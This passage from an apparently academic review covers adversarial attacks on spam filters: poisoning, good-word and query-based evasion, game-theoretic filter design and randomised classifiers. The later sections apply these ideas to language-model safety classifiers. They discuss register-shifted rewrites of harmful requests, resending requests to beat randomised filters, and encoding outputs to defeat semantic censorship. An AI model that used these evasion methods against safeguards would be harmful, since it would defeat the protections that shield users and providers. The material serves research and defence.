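Nelson and colleagues' best defence was to check each new message before the filter learned from it. They trained a small filter with and without the message and compared the two versions on 50 other emails. On average, each dictionary message caused at least 6.8 more errors on legitimate mail, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 more. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. It didn't catch attacks aimed at a single email, since those do no harm until that email arrives.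 They also tried moving the filter's thresholds to make up for the inflated scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but SpamBayes then labelled almost all of the spam "unsure".

Two years earlier, Graham-Cumming had examined the evidence on whether poisoning was a real problem. He noticed that companies' opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, claimed poisoning worked against statistical ones, while Process Software, which sold a statistical filter, said spammers tried it very often with little or no success. After reviewing the published experiments and running one of his own, he concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

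His own attack had needed hundreds of thousands of messages. Nelson and colleagues needed only 101, which makes it harder to call poisoning "impractical", at least against a filter that learns from one organisation's mail. A large provider would be a more difficult target. Hotmail trained its filter on a random sample of its users' mail, so an attacker would have had to send about 1% of all the mail those users received to supply 1% of the training messages. Neither study reports that poisoning disabled a filter in everyday use. It is also unclear what most spammers would gain from poisoning, since a ruined filter helps every spammer equally but only the attacker does the work.

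### Evidence outside the text

A spammer can easily change the wording of a message, but the message still has to come from some computer. Providers therefore record how much spam each internet address and domain has sent and how often recipients complained about it. Mail from an address with a bad reputation may never reach the text filter, however many good words it contains. Many providers also share blacklists of bad addresses.

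Reputation is of little use if anyone can send mail in someone else's name, as the original email system allowed. Three standards now address this problem. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against a public key. DMARC links these checks to the sender's address that the recipient sees, and lets the domain's owner ask other providers to reject mail that fails. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank, for example. But the checks only establish which domain sent a message, so a spammer who owns a domain can pass all three.

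*Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, reports that blacklists and the closure of badly secured mail servers pushed spammers towards more sophisticated methods, such as botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Each computer in a botnet has its own address, often with no history of sending spam. Botnets made sending spam more complicated but not very expensive. In 2011, criminals could buy access to 1,000 hijacked computers for about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia.

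### Cutting off payment

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and visited the sites, concentrating on those that sold drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They also made over 100 purchases and identified the bank that received the seller's money for 76 of them.

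A few companies handled much of the business at every stage. One Russian registrar, for example, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But spammers could easily switch if a registrar or hosting company cut them off, because new domains cost less than a dollar each in bulk and there were thousands of hosting companies.

Banks were much harder to replace. Just three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That figure assumes that every site belonging to a brand used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the researchers' purchases. The researchers couldn't find anyone who would set up a new merchant account in less than five days, and the providers they found held back part of the seller's money in case of problems. Over another four months of test orders, many sellers changed banks, but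 only one new bank appeared.

They proposed that banks issuing credit cards in Western countries refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. In a passage quoted in Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*, they argued that a few undercover purchases could keep a blacklist of those banks up to date faster than sellers could find new ones. With text filters, the spammer can usually adapt faster.

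The pressure came through complaints. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that Visa and MasterCard don't allow merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. When a card network receives a complaint, it warns the merchant's bank, which has to investigate. The bank faces growing fines if it doesn't contest the complaint and the sales continue. From late 2011, brand owners made test purchases and filed complaints against sellers of drugs and pirated software. Many merchant accounts closed soon afterwards, and several software sellers shut down, at least for a time. Drug sellers held out better, partly by offering generic drugs under their chemical names so that trademark owners had less to complain about.

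Sellers also tried to avoid the test purchases. According to McCoy (2016), payment processors that worked with counterfeiters had built systems to reject investigators' orders while accepting those from real customers. These systems combined ordinary fraud detection with blacklists that the processors shared. Investigators now had to look like ordinary customers to get past a filter, and sellers lost business whenever they rejected a genuine customer.

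Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before. Payment pressure also affects only spam that sells something by credit card. Its advantage over filters for that kind of spam is that it works however the advertisement is worded.

### Which spam techniques died out

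If filters influence what spammers do, a technique should become rarer once filters can detect it. Several studies have looked for this decline using SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of hand-written rules. Each rule checks for one feature, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and adds points to the message's score if the feature is present. Old rules therefore record which techniques spammers were using when the rules were written.

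Pu and Webb did the first large study of this kind in 2006. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated it with 169,274 spam messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007 and compared their results with Pu and Webb's.

| What happened to the feature | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Survived | 13% | 31% |
| Varied or mixed | 39% | 18% |

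About half of the features died out in both studies, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to create their own, which also counted a feature as extinct if it had hardly ever appeared. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages sent to decoy addresses from 1998 to 2010. Each version's new rules generally matched the most spam around its release and less afterwards, though the 2009 version was too recent to judge. Version 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

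The new rules didn't necessarily cause spammers to change tactics. Developers write rules for whatever is common at the time, and a tactic at its peak will probably become rarer anyway. In one of the study's examples, spammers broke up suspicious words with invisible formatting code. This became less common after SpamAssassin added rules against it in 2004, but the decline had already begun at the end of 2003, so SpamAssassin's rules can't have started it. Other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

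The features that disappeared were ones that developers of spam software could fix once and for all. Before SpamAssassin checked for them, 23% of spam had a badly forged Outlook message number and 13% had a subject line entirely in capitals. Afterwards, each fell to about 1%. Five of the ten surviving features that the researchers list concern how the sending computer introduced itself to the receiving server. One of these rose from 2% of spam to 9% after SpamAssassin began checking for it. Spam from botnets, which are networks of hijacked home computers, often has such features, so they may have spread because botnets did. Spammers apparently gained more from botnets than they lost by being easier to recognise.

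Some simple text features also kept working. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) describes a rule that checked for a particular format in the hidden markers that separate the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of a large spam collection and no legitimate messages. SpamAssassin's rules are public, so any spammer could have looked it up and changed the format. The post argues from this example that publishing a rule doesn't necessarily make it ineffective.

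Spammers don't all adapt at the same speed. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that in 2010, the newest filter rules were the best match for only 60% of spam, and older versions did better on the rest. Some senders were presumably still using old software. The researchers also saw signs that spammers were returning to techniques from 2006 that the newest version no longer detected as well. They suggested combining old and new filters, because removing outdated rules may let old spam back in.

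This history covers only part of what filters did. Calais Guerra and colleagues switched off SpamAssassin's blacklist checks because they couldn't reconstruct what the lists had contained years earlier. Their study therefore can't show how much of the spam blacklists would have stopped, or whether text rules were the reason spammers dropped a technique.

### Authentication rules and AI-written spam

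Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email service in 2025. The authentication rules most directly reduce unauthenticated mail, but spammers can still comply by setting up authentication for their own domains. The limit on complaints may matter more to spammers because it applies even to authenticated mail.

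Hotoğlu (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Spam Filters*, cites reports that Gmail and Yahoo each stop 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Even if these figures are accurate, we can't tell from them which defence is responsible, because a large provider uses text filters, reputation, authentication and user reports together. To separate their effects, a provider would have to switch them off one at a time and count what got through. The experiments with padded spam did isolate single defences, but they used stored mail and attackers who didn't adapt to the defence. So there is good evidence that retraining and splitting can defeat a known attack, but we lack good evidence of how much spam either one keeps out of inboxes today.

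Language models have also removed one of the obstacles to rewriting spam that Graham saw in 2003, because they can put every message into another style. Hotoğlu built six neural-network text filters and tested them on AI-written emails and on messages with altered characters, words and sentences. The AI-written emails included legitimate ones, so a filter couldn't do well just by treating all AI writing as spam. But the public collections of real mail in the study date from 2007 or earlier. If a filter trained on that mail misses a new AI-written message, the cause might be the AI's style or a change in what spam is about. Testing only the text also leaves out the sender's reputation, which rewriting a message can't improve.

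Graham's other objection, that toned-down advertising would sell less, doesn't apply to fraud that has nothing to advertise. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to make a payment. The message is meant to sound like routine office mail, so it needs no padding and may contain no words typical of spam. If the criminal has broken into the real person's account, the message also comes from an authenticated sender with a good reputation. Victims often pay by bank transfer, which complaints to card networks can't stop. Hotoğlu cites FBI figures showing 21,489 complaints about this kind of fraud in 2023, with losses of $2.9 billion.

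## How should a classifier allow for an adversary who adapts to it?

Retraining on padded spam only helps once spammers have started sending it. A designer who knew what spammers wanted, and what they lost by each change to a message, could in principle predict their next move and prepare the filter in advance. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) made an early attempt at this by treating spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own payoffs.

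### The spammer's cheapest disguise

The filter's score rises with each correct verdict and falls with each mistake, especially when it blocks legitimate mail. Each feature the filter checks also lowers the score, to reflect the burden of measuring it. Checking an email for a word takes almost no effort, but in counter-terrorism, for example, measuring one more feature may take staff and expensive equipment and intrude on people's privacy. The designer should include a feature only if it improves the verdicts enough to outweigh that burden.

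In this model, the spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets through. Each change to a message reduces the spammer's net gain, either because it takes effort or because it makes the message worse at selling. The model assumes that legitimate senders do not change how they write.

Ideally, the designer would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues considered this impractical because the number of possible strategies grows very quickly as the filter uses more features. Instead, they worked out three moves: the designer trains a naive Bayes filter as if nobody were trying to evade it, the spammer finds the best way past that filter, and the designer finds the best response to the spammer's strategy.

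To get a blocked message through, the spammer needs the cheapest set of changes that brings its score down to the threshold:

minimise Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (reduction in score from each change) ≥ score − threshold

If even the cheapest set costs more than getting through is worth, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

The designer's reply starts from the fact that legitimate mail is the same as before. Only the probability of seeing a given message x′ from a spammer has changed. It now includes every original message x that the spammer would disguise as x′:

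P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

If the spammer would have disguised x′ itself, x′ no longer arrives as spam in its original form, so the filter drops its own probability from the sum. The filter then weighs the evidence as usual, using the new probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose the odds that a certain type of advertisement is spam are 40 to 1, which gives it a score of log 40, or about 3.7. Blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as missing spam, so the threshold is log 10, or about 2.3. The spammer has to lower the score by 1.4. Getting through is worth 10, and there are three possible edits:

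| Edit | Reduction in score | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Add a word common in office mail | 3.0 | 1 |
| Make the sales pitch vaguer | 0.5 | 4 |
| Remove the link to the shop | 4.0 | 15 |

A vaguer pitch doesn't lower the score enough. Removing the link does, but costs more than the spammer would gain. Adding the office word also lowers the score enough and leaves a profit of 9, so the spammer adds it.

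The filter's best reply depends on who else uses the word. Suppose the provider receives 220 messages of this type:

| | Spam before the edit | Spam after the edit | Legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word | 200 | 0 | 5 |
| With the word | 10 | 210 | 5 |

Before the edit, the odds of spam are only 2 to 1 for messages with the word, so delivering them is the right decision. Afterwards, the odds are 42 to 1, and every message without the word is legitimate. The best rule is now to block messages with the word and deliver those without it, which is the reverse of the old rule. Legitimate senders use the word as often as before, but spammers copied it because doing so was worthwhile at a cost of 1.

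We can assign a penalty of 1 to each missed spam message and 10 to each blocked legitimate message. The original rule's total penalty was 60 before the spammers' edit and is 260 after it. The reversed rule uses the spammers' disguise to identify their messages, so its total is 50, lower than the original rule's total even before the edit.

### Results on real spam

Dalvi and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. One of their collections, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. They set the spammer's gain at 20 per message and tried three kinds of disguise. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

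| Disguise | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to the spam got all of it past the ordinary filter. Since the legitimate mail was a discussion among linguists, the most effective words were presumably academic ones. The adjusted filter caught as much of this disguised spam as the ordinary filter had caught of the undisguised spam. It blocked no legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers rarely send a message unaltered, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate.

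Of these disguises, synonym substitution is the most like a register shift, because it replaces the suspicious words instead of outweighing them. It fooled the ordinary filter less often than padding did, but adjusting the filter also helped less against it, and the adjusted filter still missed about a third of the spam.

### Later rounds and wrong guesses

The simulated spammer in these tests did exactly what the designer had predicted and had no chance to respond to the adjusted filter. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that the analysis covers only the first two replies in a longer exchange. In the worked example, a spammer who discovers the reversed rule can leave the word out, and all the spam gets through again.

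Dalvi and colleagues continued the game in a simplified form, where the spammer treated each new filter as an ordinary naive Bayes filter. When spammers added words to their messages, the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values. The added words became evidence of spam, so spammers dropped them. The next filter then counted the same words as evidence of legitimate mail, and spammers added them again. The adjusted filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round.

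Li and Vorobeychik instead propose simulating the contest between spammer and filter before releasing the filter. The designer adds disguised spam to the training data, retrains the filter, disguises the spam again to beat the new filter, and repeats. They write that adding disguised examples only once gives little protection. They prove that if the repeated process settles, it minimises an upper bound on the filter's losses against the kind of spammer it simulates.

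A designer also has to know what spammers know and want. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew all the other's costs and payoffs and that the spammer knew the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic because attackers normally have to learn about it by experimenting.

*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) tests what happens when a filter's designer guesses wrong about the spammer. Its filter simulates many possible spammers with different costs and beliefs. For each incoming message, the filter weights every original that could have been altered to produce it by how often the simulated spammers would have made that change. The first test used 4,601 emails and tracked 54 words. When spammers could add a single word, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 50% of the spam and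 the new filter missed 18%. On the Ling-Spam dataset, adding two words got all the spam past naive Bayes but only about 6% past the new filter.

They then compared it with a filter that assumed one exact value for the spammer's belief about being caught. The two did about equally well when that value was right. As the spammer's real belief moved away from the assumed value, the second filter became less accurate, while the first filter's accuracy stayed above 87% in every test. However, allowing for too many kinds of spammer made the first filter less accurate against a predictable one.

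Even this filter relies on an assumption about how spammers will change their messages. With 54 words that can each be present or absent, there are 2⁵⁴ possible versions of a message, so Naveiro and colleagues simulated only spammers who added one or two words. Their simulation did not include spammers who rewrote the whole message.

### Committing to a rule first

A designer can also choose a rule that works reasonably well even when spammers know it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The table shows the total cost of each possible rule in the worked example.

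| The filter blocks | Spammers write as before | Spammers add the word | Spammers use whichever version gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only messages without the word | 60 | 260 | 260 |
| Only messages with the word | 250 | 50 | 260 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 210 | 210 | 210 |

If spammers will find out the rule, the best choice is to block both versions and ignore the word, which is no longer useful evidence because spammers can copy it so easily. The filter now relies on the link, which would cost the spammer 15 to remove. It also blocks messages it used to let through from the five legitimate senders who used the word.

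In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) developed a way to train filters for this kind of game. They rejected two common assumptions. One is that the spammer wants to do the filter as much harm as possible, which is too pessimistic because spammers want to make money. The other is that both sides move at the same time, which doesn't hold if spammers can test the filter first.

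In one version of Brückner and Scheffer's model, all senders want a low spam score but also want to change their messages as little as possible. Ordinary training tries to make spam score at least 1 above the threshold and legitimate mail at least 1 below it. Their method requires spam to score at least 1 + κ above the threshold but legitimate mail only 1 − κ below it, where κ is how far the designer expects scores to fall. This expected drop grows with the sum of the filter's squared weights, so a filter that depends on a few heavily weighted words has to allow for larger drops. This fits Lowd and Meek's earlier finding that their maximum entropy filter became harder to attack when they penalised large weights.

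Brückner and Scheffer trained several filters on 400 old messages at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. Their best version did significantly better than logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against a filter based on simultaneous moves, the corresponding counts were 16 and 14. The advantage over ordinary filters shrank with more training data, and the methods were nearly equal on a collection that covered three months.

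The later mail was real, but its senders had never encountered these filters. The results therefore show that filters trained this way cope better as spam changes over the years, but not how well they would withstand someone attacking them directly.

### When honest people adjust too

Legitimate senders sometimes have reasons to change their behaviour too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could admit children based on the number of books at home, but parents who heard about this could fill their attics with books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, the designer publishes a rule, and everyone who would gain from changing their features does so, whether or not they deserve to be accepted. The designer wants to classify people by what they were like before they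 changed.

Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 50 more to get a child admitted. The school should set the cut-off at 150. Families with 100 to 149 books will buy enough to reach it, and families with fewer than 100 won't, because they would need more than 50. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but some families that already had 100 books had to buy more. Hardt and colleagues' measure of success counts only correct decisions and ignores this expense.

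The same reasoning works with many features if each combination takes a set amount of effort and people need only make the extra effort when they move to a harder one. Two people whose features take the same effort can copy each other with no extra effort, so no rule can tell them apart. The best rule therefore ranks people by the effort their features take and sets a cut-off high enough to allow for the extra effort they are willing to make. Hardt and colleagues proved that, without this assumption about effort, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always do it unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats their model as one case of a broader problem, where predictions change the behaviour they are meant to predict.

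They tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places. Half of the reviews were spam. They assumed that spammers would lose a lot by removing links or phone numbers and very little by writing more words or using more capitals. In simulations, their method beat an ordinary classifier even when spammers gamed the rules only a little and the assumed losses were partly wrong. But the researchers had chosen the losses themselves and called the values "rather arbitrary". *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports that the method's accuracy also declined as gaming increased.

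These models make different predictions about a feature that honest and hostile senders share, such as clinical shorthand. Under Dalvi and colleagues' rule, shorthand becomes a sign of bad intent once enough impostors use it, which penalises clinicians who have always written that way. In Hardt and colleagues' model, clinicians also adapt to the classifier, so they may have to supply more evidence just to be treated as they were before.

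Brückner and Scheffer's model predicts that most honest senders will change very little, because their messages already get through. When the model penalized changes least, spammers added about 15 words per message and deleted 18, while legitimate senders added and deleted fewer than two. They expected newsletters to be an exception, since their senders have to avoid triggering filters. A clinician whose questions are often refused would be in a similar position.

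In all three models, shorthand is useful evidence only if imitating it takes more effort than getting through is worth to an impostor. An impostor can now use a language model to write it with almost no effort. The features that remain hard to manipulate are the ones the sender needs, such as the link in an advertisement or the harmful thing a request asks for.

Some changes are real improvements rather than gaming. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) studied people who can respond to a rule by improving, as a student might by studying harder. Someone who removes the dangerous part of a request has likewise changed what the classifier is supposed to judge, and should get an answer.

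### Should the filter make random decisions?

A filter could also make its verdicts less predictable. In the worked example, it could always block messages without the office word and randomly block just over 90% of those with it. Adding the word would then give a spammer less than a 10% chance of gaining 10, which isn't worth the cost of 1. The 200 spammers would leave their messages unchanged, and the total cost would be about 96 instead of 100. But this small improvement disappears if spammers can add the word once and resend the message until it gets through.

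Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a provider that picks one of two filters at random for each message. The attacker watches the verdicts and tries to build a copy. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of messages and the provider uses one of them with probability p, even the best copy will be wrong about this often:

attacker's error = Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

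The attacker's best copy is wrong most often when the provider flips a fair coin to choose between two filters. For example, suppose the filters make errors on 4% and 6% of messages and disagree on 8%. Flipping a coin raises the provider's error rate from 4% to 5%, but makes the attacker's best copy wrong 4% of the time. If the provider cares equally about reducing its own errors and increasing the attacker's, it should flip the coin. If it cares nine times as much about its own errors, it should always use the better filter. Vorobeychik and Li found that an uneven mixture is almost never the best choice. When they also modelled the attack itself, a fair coin was best against highly targeted attacks, while using only the better filter was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

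Choosing between filters at random protects the provider only to the extent that the filters disagree, and two accurate filters can't disagree often. When Vorobeychik and Li trained pairs of spam filters on separate halves of the available features, randomising between them made the filters considerably harder to copy. With more training data, the two filters became more alike and the benefit shrank.

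Lowd and Meek object to deliberate mistakes because a spammer can average the results of repeated tests, and the same objection applies to choosing between two filters by coin flip. If a spammer sends ten copies of a message, the chance that the same filter judges all ten is 1 in 512, so the spammer will almost certainly find out whether the filters disagree about it. Averaging doesn't reveal which filter will judge the next message, which is why the attacker's error in Vorobeychik and Li's formula never reaches zero. But the spammer can look for a message that gets past both filters.

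Finding such a message may take more changes than beating one filter, so randomising can still make an attack take more work. It helps less when the attacker needs to succeed only once. If a chatbot's classifier lets a harmful request through half the time, someone who keeps resending it will need two attempts on average.

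## How much must an attacker learn about a filter, and can any filter be safe?

Besides their good-word experiments, Lowd and Meek studied the general question of how many test messages an active attacker needs, which they called the adversarial classifier reverse engineering problem. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and each further test shows only whether the filter blocks the message.

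Getting something through is trivial, since the attacker already has a message that passes. The hard part is getting through something close to what the attacker wants to send. The problem therefore includes an ideal message, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and a cost for departing from it. For a message x and an ideal message xᵃ:

cost(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would normally have a higher cost than removing most other words. The attacker looks for a message that passes the filter at the lowest possible cost, or within some fixed factor of it. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if the number of tests needed to find such a message grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the filter's description.

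Some filters are not learnable in this sense. Suppose a filter passes only two of all possible messages, and the attacker knows the one that serves them less well. The filter blocks everything else they try until they find the better one, and with 50 words that can each be present or absent, there are about 10¹⁵ messages to try. Nobody could use such a filter for email. An attacker learns much more from each test of the linear filters people did use, such as naive Bayes and maximum entropy.

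### Linear filters

If features can take any numerical value, an attacker can efficiently find an attack whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum. The proof uses the fact that the lowest-cost attack changes a single feature. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. Each unit of change in feature A lowers the score by 3 and costs 2, and each unit of change in feature B lowers it by 2 and costs 1. Changing only B costs 3, changing only A costs 4, and any mixture costs something in between.

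To find the best feature, the attacker first looks for a message near the threshold, as in the good-word searches, and moves it very close to the threshold by repeated halving. The attacker then changes each of the other features until the verdict flips. The less a feature has to change, the larger its weight.

This doesn't work when a filter records only whether a word is present, because the attacker can't vary the amount of the word. Lowd and Meek proved that, in this case, even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight matters only if the other words in some message bring the score very close to the threshold, and no known method can always find such a combination efficiently.

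But the attacker doesn't need to know what every word does. If all changes count equally, an efficient method can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a message that already passes and lists every difference between it and the attacker's ideal message. It undoes any difference that isn't needed to pass, and replaces any two differences with one new one if the message still passes. It stops when neither step is possible.

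Suppose the score has to fall by at least 10, and the smallest solution is two changes worth 5 each. An attacker who has made five changes worth 2 each can replace two of them with one worth 5, replace two more the same way, and then undo the fifth. Lowd and Meek proved that a replacement like this is always available if a message has more than twice the minimum number of changes. An attacker who has made three changes worth 3.4 each is stuck with one more than the minimum, because replacing two of them with one worth 5 would lower the total to 8.4.

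Lowd and Meek tried this method on the two Hotmail filters from their good-word experiments. They ran 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and word list, always with the same spam message as the ideal.

| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median changes | Median tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
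| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

At least half of the successful attacks came within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst made 50% more than the minimum, while the theorem allows up to 100% more. Using a shorter word list cut the number of tests by about 90% and added a few changes to the message. These figures exclude the 16% of attacks on naive Bayes and 28% on maximum entropy that failed at the start because no change to the words in the body flipped the verdict.

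On a conference poster, Lowd and Meek called their algorithms practical. That description seems fair for a spammer with millions of emails to send, although one attack on naive Bayes took nearly 6.5 million tests. They designed the method to be easy to analyse, and their good-word searches show that an attacker who knows something about email can succeed with fewer tests.

### Evading a filter without reconstructing it

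*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results to a much larger family of filters. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear filter divides the space of possible messages into two convex sides, while a convex-inducing classifier needs only one side to be convex. For example, a filter that blocks a message only when several linear filters all flag it has a convex blocked side, and a detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic has a convex passing side.

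The number of tests needed to map the whole boundary of a convex set can grow exponentially with the number of features, but an attacker needs only one low-cost point outside the set. With two features and the cost formula above, the messages with a cost of at most C form a diamond around the ideal message. With D features, the shape has 2D corners, each of which differs from the ideal message in just one feature. If the blocked side is convex and the filter blocks every corner, it must block everything between them, so the minimum cost of a passing message is at least C. If any corner passes, the minimum is at most C. The attacker can narrow down the minimum by repeating this with different values of C.

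Suppose a filter has 100 features and the attacker knows that the smallest change that will get a message past it measures between 1 and 16 units. The attacker can find a change within 10% of that minimum in five rounds of at most 200 tests each, leaving most of the filter's boundary unexplored. Nelson and colleagues also found a faster method, and proved that in the worst case any method needs at least as many tests as there are features.

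If only the passing side is convex, it may extend into the diamond between two corners, so testing the corners isn't enough. They instead used a randomised search, in which the number of tests grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. That counts as efficient in theory, but with 100 features the fifth power is ten billion.

The definition of cost matters even more. If cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal message instead of the sum of the changes, and the blocked side is convex, the number of tests needed in the worst case is at least

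((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

where ε is how far above the minimum the attacker is willing to go. With 100 features and a margin of 10%, this comes to about 10³⁷. The filters are the same ones that took 1,000 tests before.

Nelson and colleagues list several obstacles for a real attacker. The attacker may not know all the features, and the filter's verdicts may be unreliable. The theory also assumes the attacker can test any combination of feature values, whereas a spammer has to write an actual email with those values. It was an open question whether the method works on a filter that learns during the attack.

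### Where register shifting fits

Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, sorts attacks by whether they influence a classifier's training or only exploit its mistakes, whether they cause false negatives or false positives, and whether they concern one text or a broad class. Poisoning a spam filter so that it blocks real mail influences training and causes false positives. A register shift, like a good-word attack, exploits existing mistakes to cause a false negative, which Barreno calls an "Exploratory Integrity" attack. It is also targeted if the sender wants an answer to one request.

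Barreno notes that an attacker with enough prior knowledge may not need to test the classifier at all. An attacker who shifts register can get such knowledge from published papers and textbooks, which show how scholars and clinicians write. The theorems about how many tests an attacker needs don't limit an attack that starts from a good guess.

They also rest on assumptions that fail for natural language. With a word-counting filter, an attacker can add one word to an email without changing any other feature. A neural network computes its features from the whole text, so changing one word may change thousands of internal numbers. There is also no reason to expect the texts it blocks to form a convex set, so it may block two requests and pass a third that seems to fall between them.

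It's also hard to say how much a change to a request should count against the attacker. Counting changed words made some sense for spam, where each change might weaken the sales pitch. But a register shift can replace nearly every word without changing the request, while a single changed word can turn a question about treating an overdose into one about causing it. Nelson and colleagues handle features that the attacker has to preserve by leaving them out of the search. But what a request asks for depends on how its words combine, so an attacker can't hold it fixed as a separate feature, and someone has to check whether each rewrite preserves the intent.

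The failure of these assumptions doesn't make a language model's classifier harder to evade. Someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't need the rewrite with the fewest changes, only one that gets a useful answer. Such a rewrite may be easy to find even when the one with the fewest changes is not.

### Can a filter judge meaning without mistakes?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can judge what texts mean well enough to block every harmful one and pass every harmless one. They call filtering by meaning "semantic censorship", as opposed to checking a text for forbidden patterns such as a list of slurs.

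Glukhov and colleagues' first argument concerns computer programs, which language models can write. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, implies that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will behave in some specified way. So no filter can catch all malware without also flagging some harmless programs. They acknowledge that this strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but add that detecting malware has proved hard in practice too.

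Their other argument also covers texts of limited length. They assume that a model can put its answer into any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter receives only the answer, with no information about which codes the user can read. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version must also be forbidden for anyone who can decode it. But any harmless text stands for a forbidden one in some code. A consistent filter therefore has to block everything or nothing.

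This result concerns whether a filter can guarantee that a text is harmless. Most people who receive a lasagne recipe have not agreed on a code in which it means something else, and a filter that also processes the user's request can often detect such a code. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover filters that process both sides of a conversation. They add that a user can request harmless pieces of something harmful in separate conversations and assemble them later, though the user must know how the pieces fit together. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely partly on measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

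Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. They assume that the model can produce every finite text and that the policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts. A list of banned phrases meets the condition, but a ban on all programs that would perform a harmful action does not. Any filter for such a ban makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden program must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

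The answer is different for real models because their maximum output length allows only finitely many texts. In principle, a perfect filter could therefore be a complete list of the forbidden ones. This is compatible with Glukhov and colleagues' result for texts of limited length because the policies are different. Amer and colleagues assume that each text is either forbidden or permitted for everyone, whereas in Glukhov and colleagues' argument, whether a text is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode.

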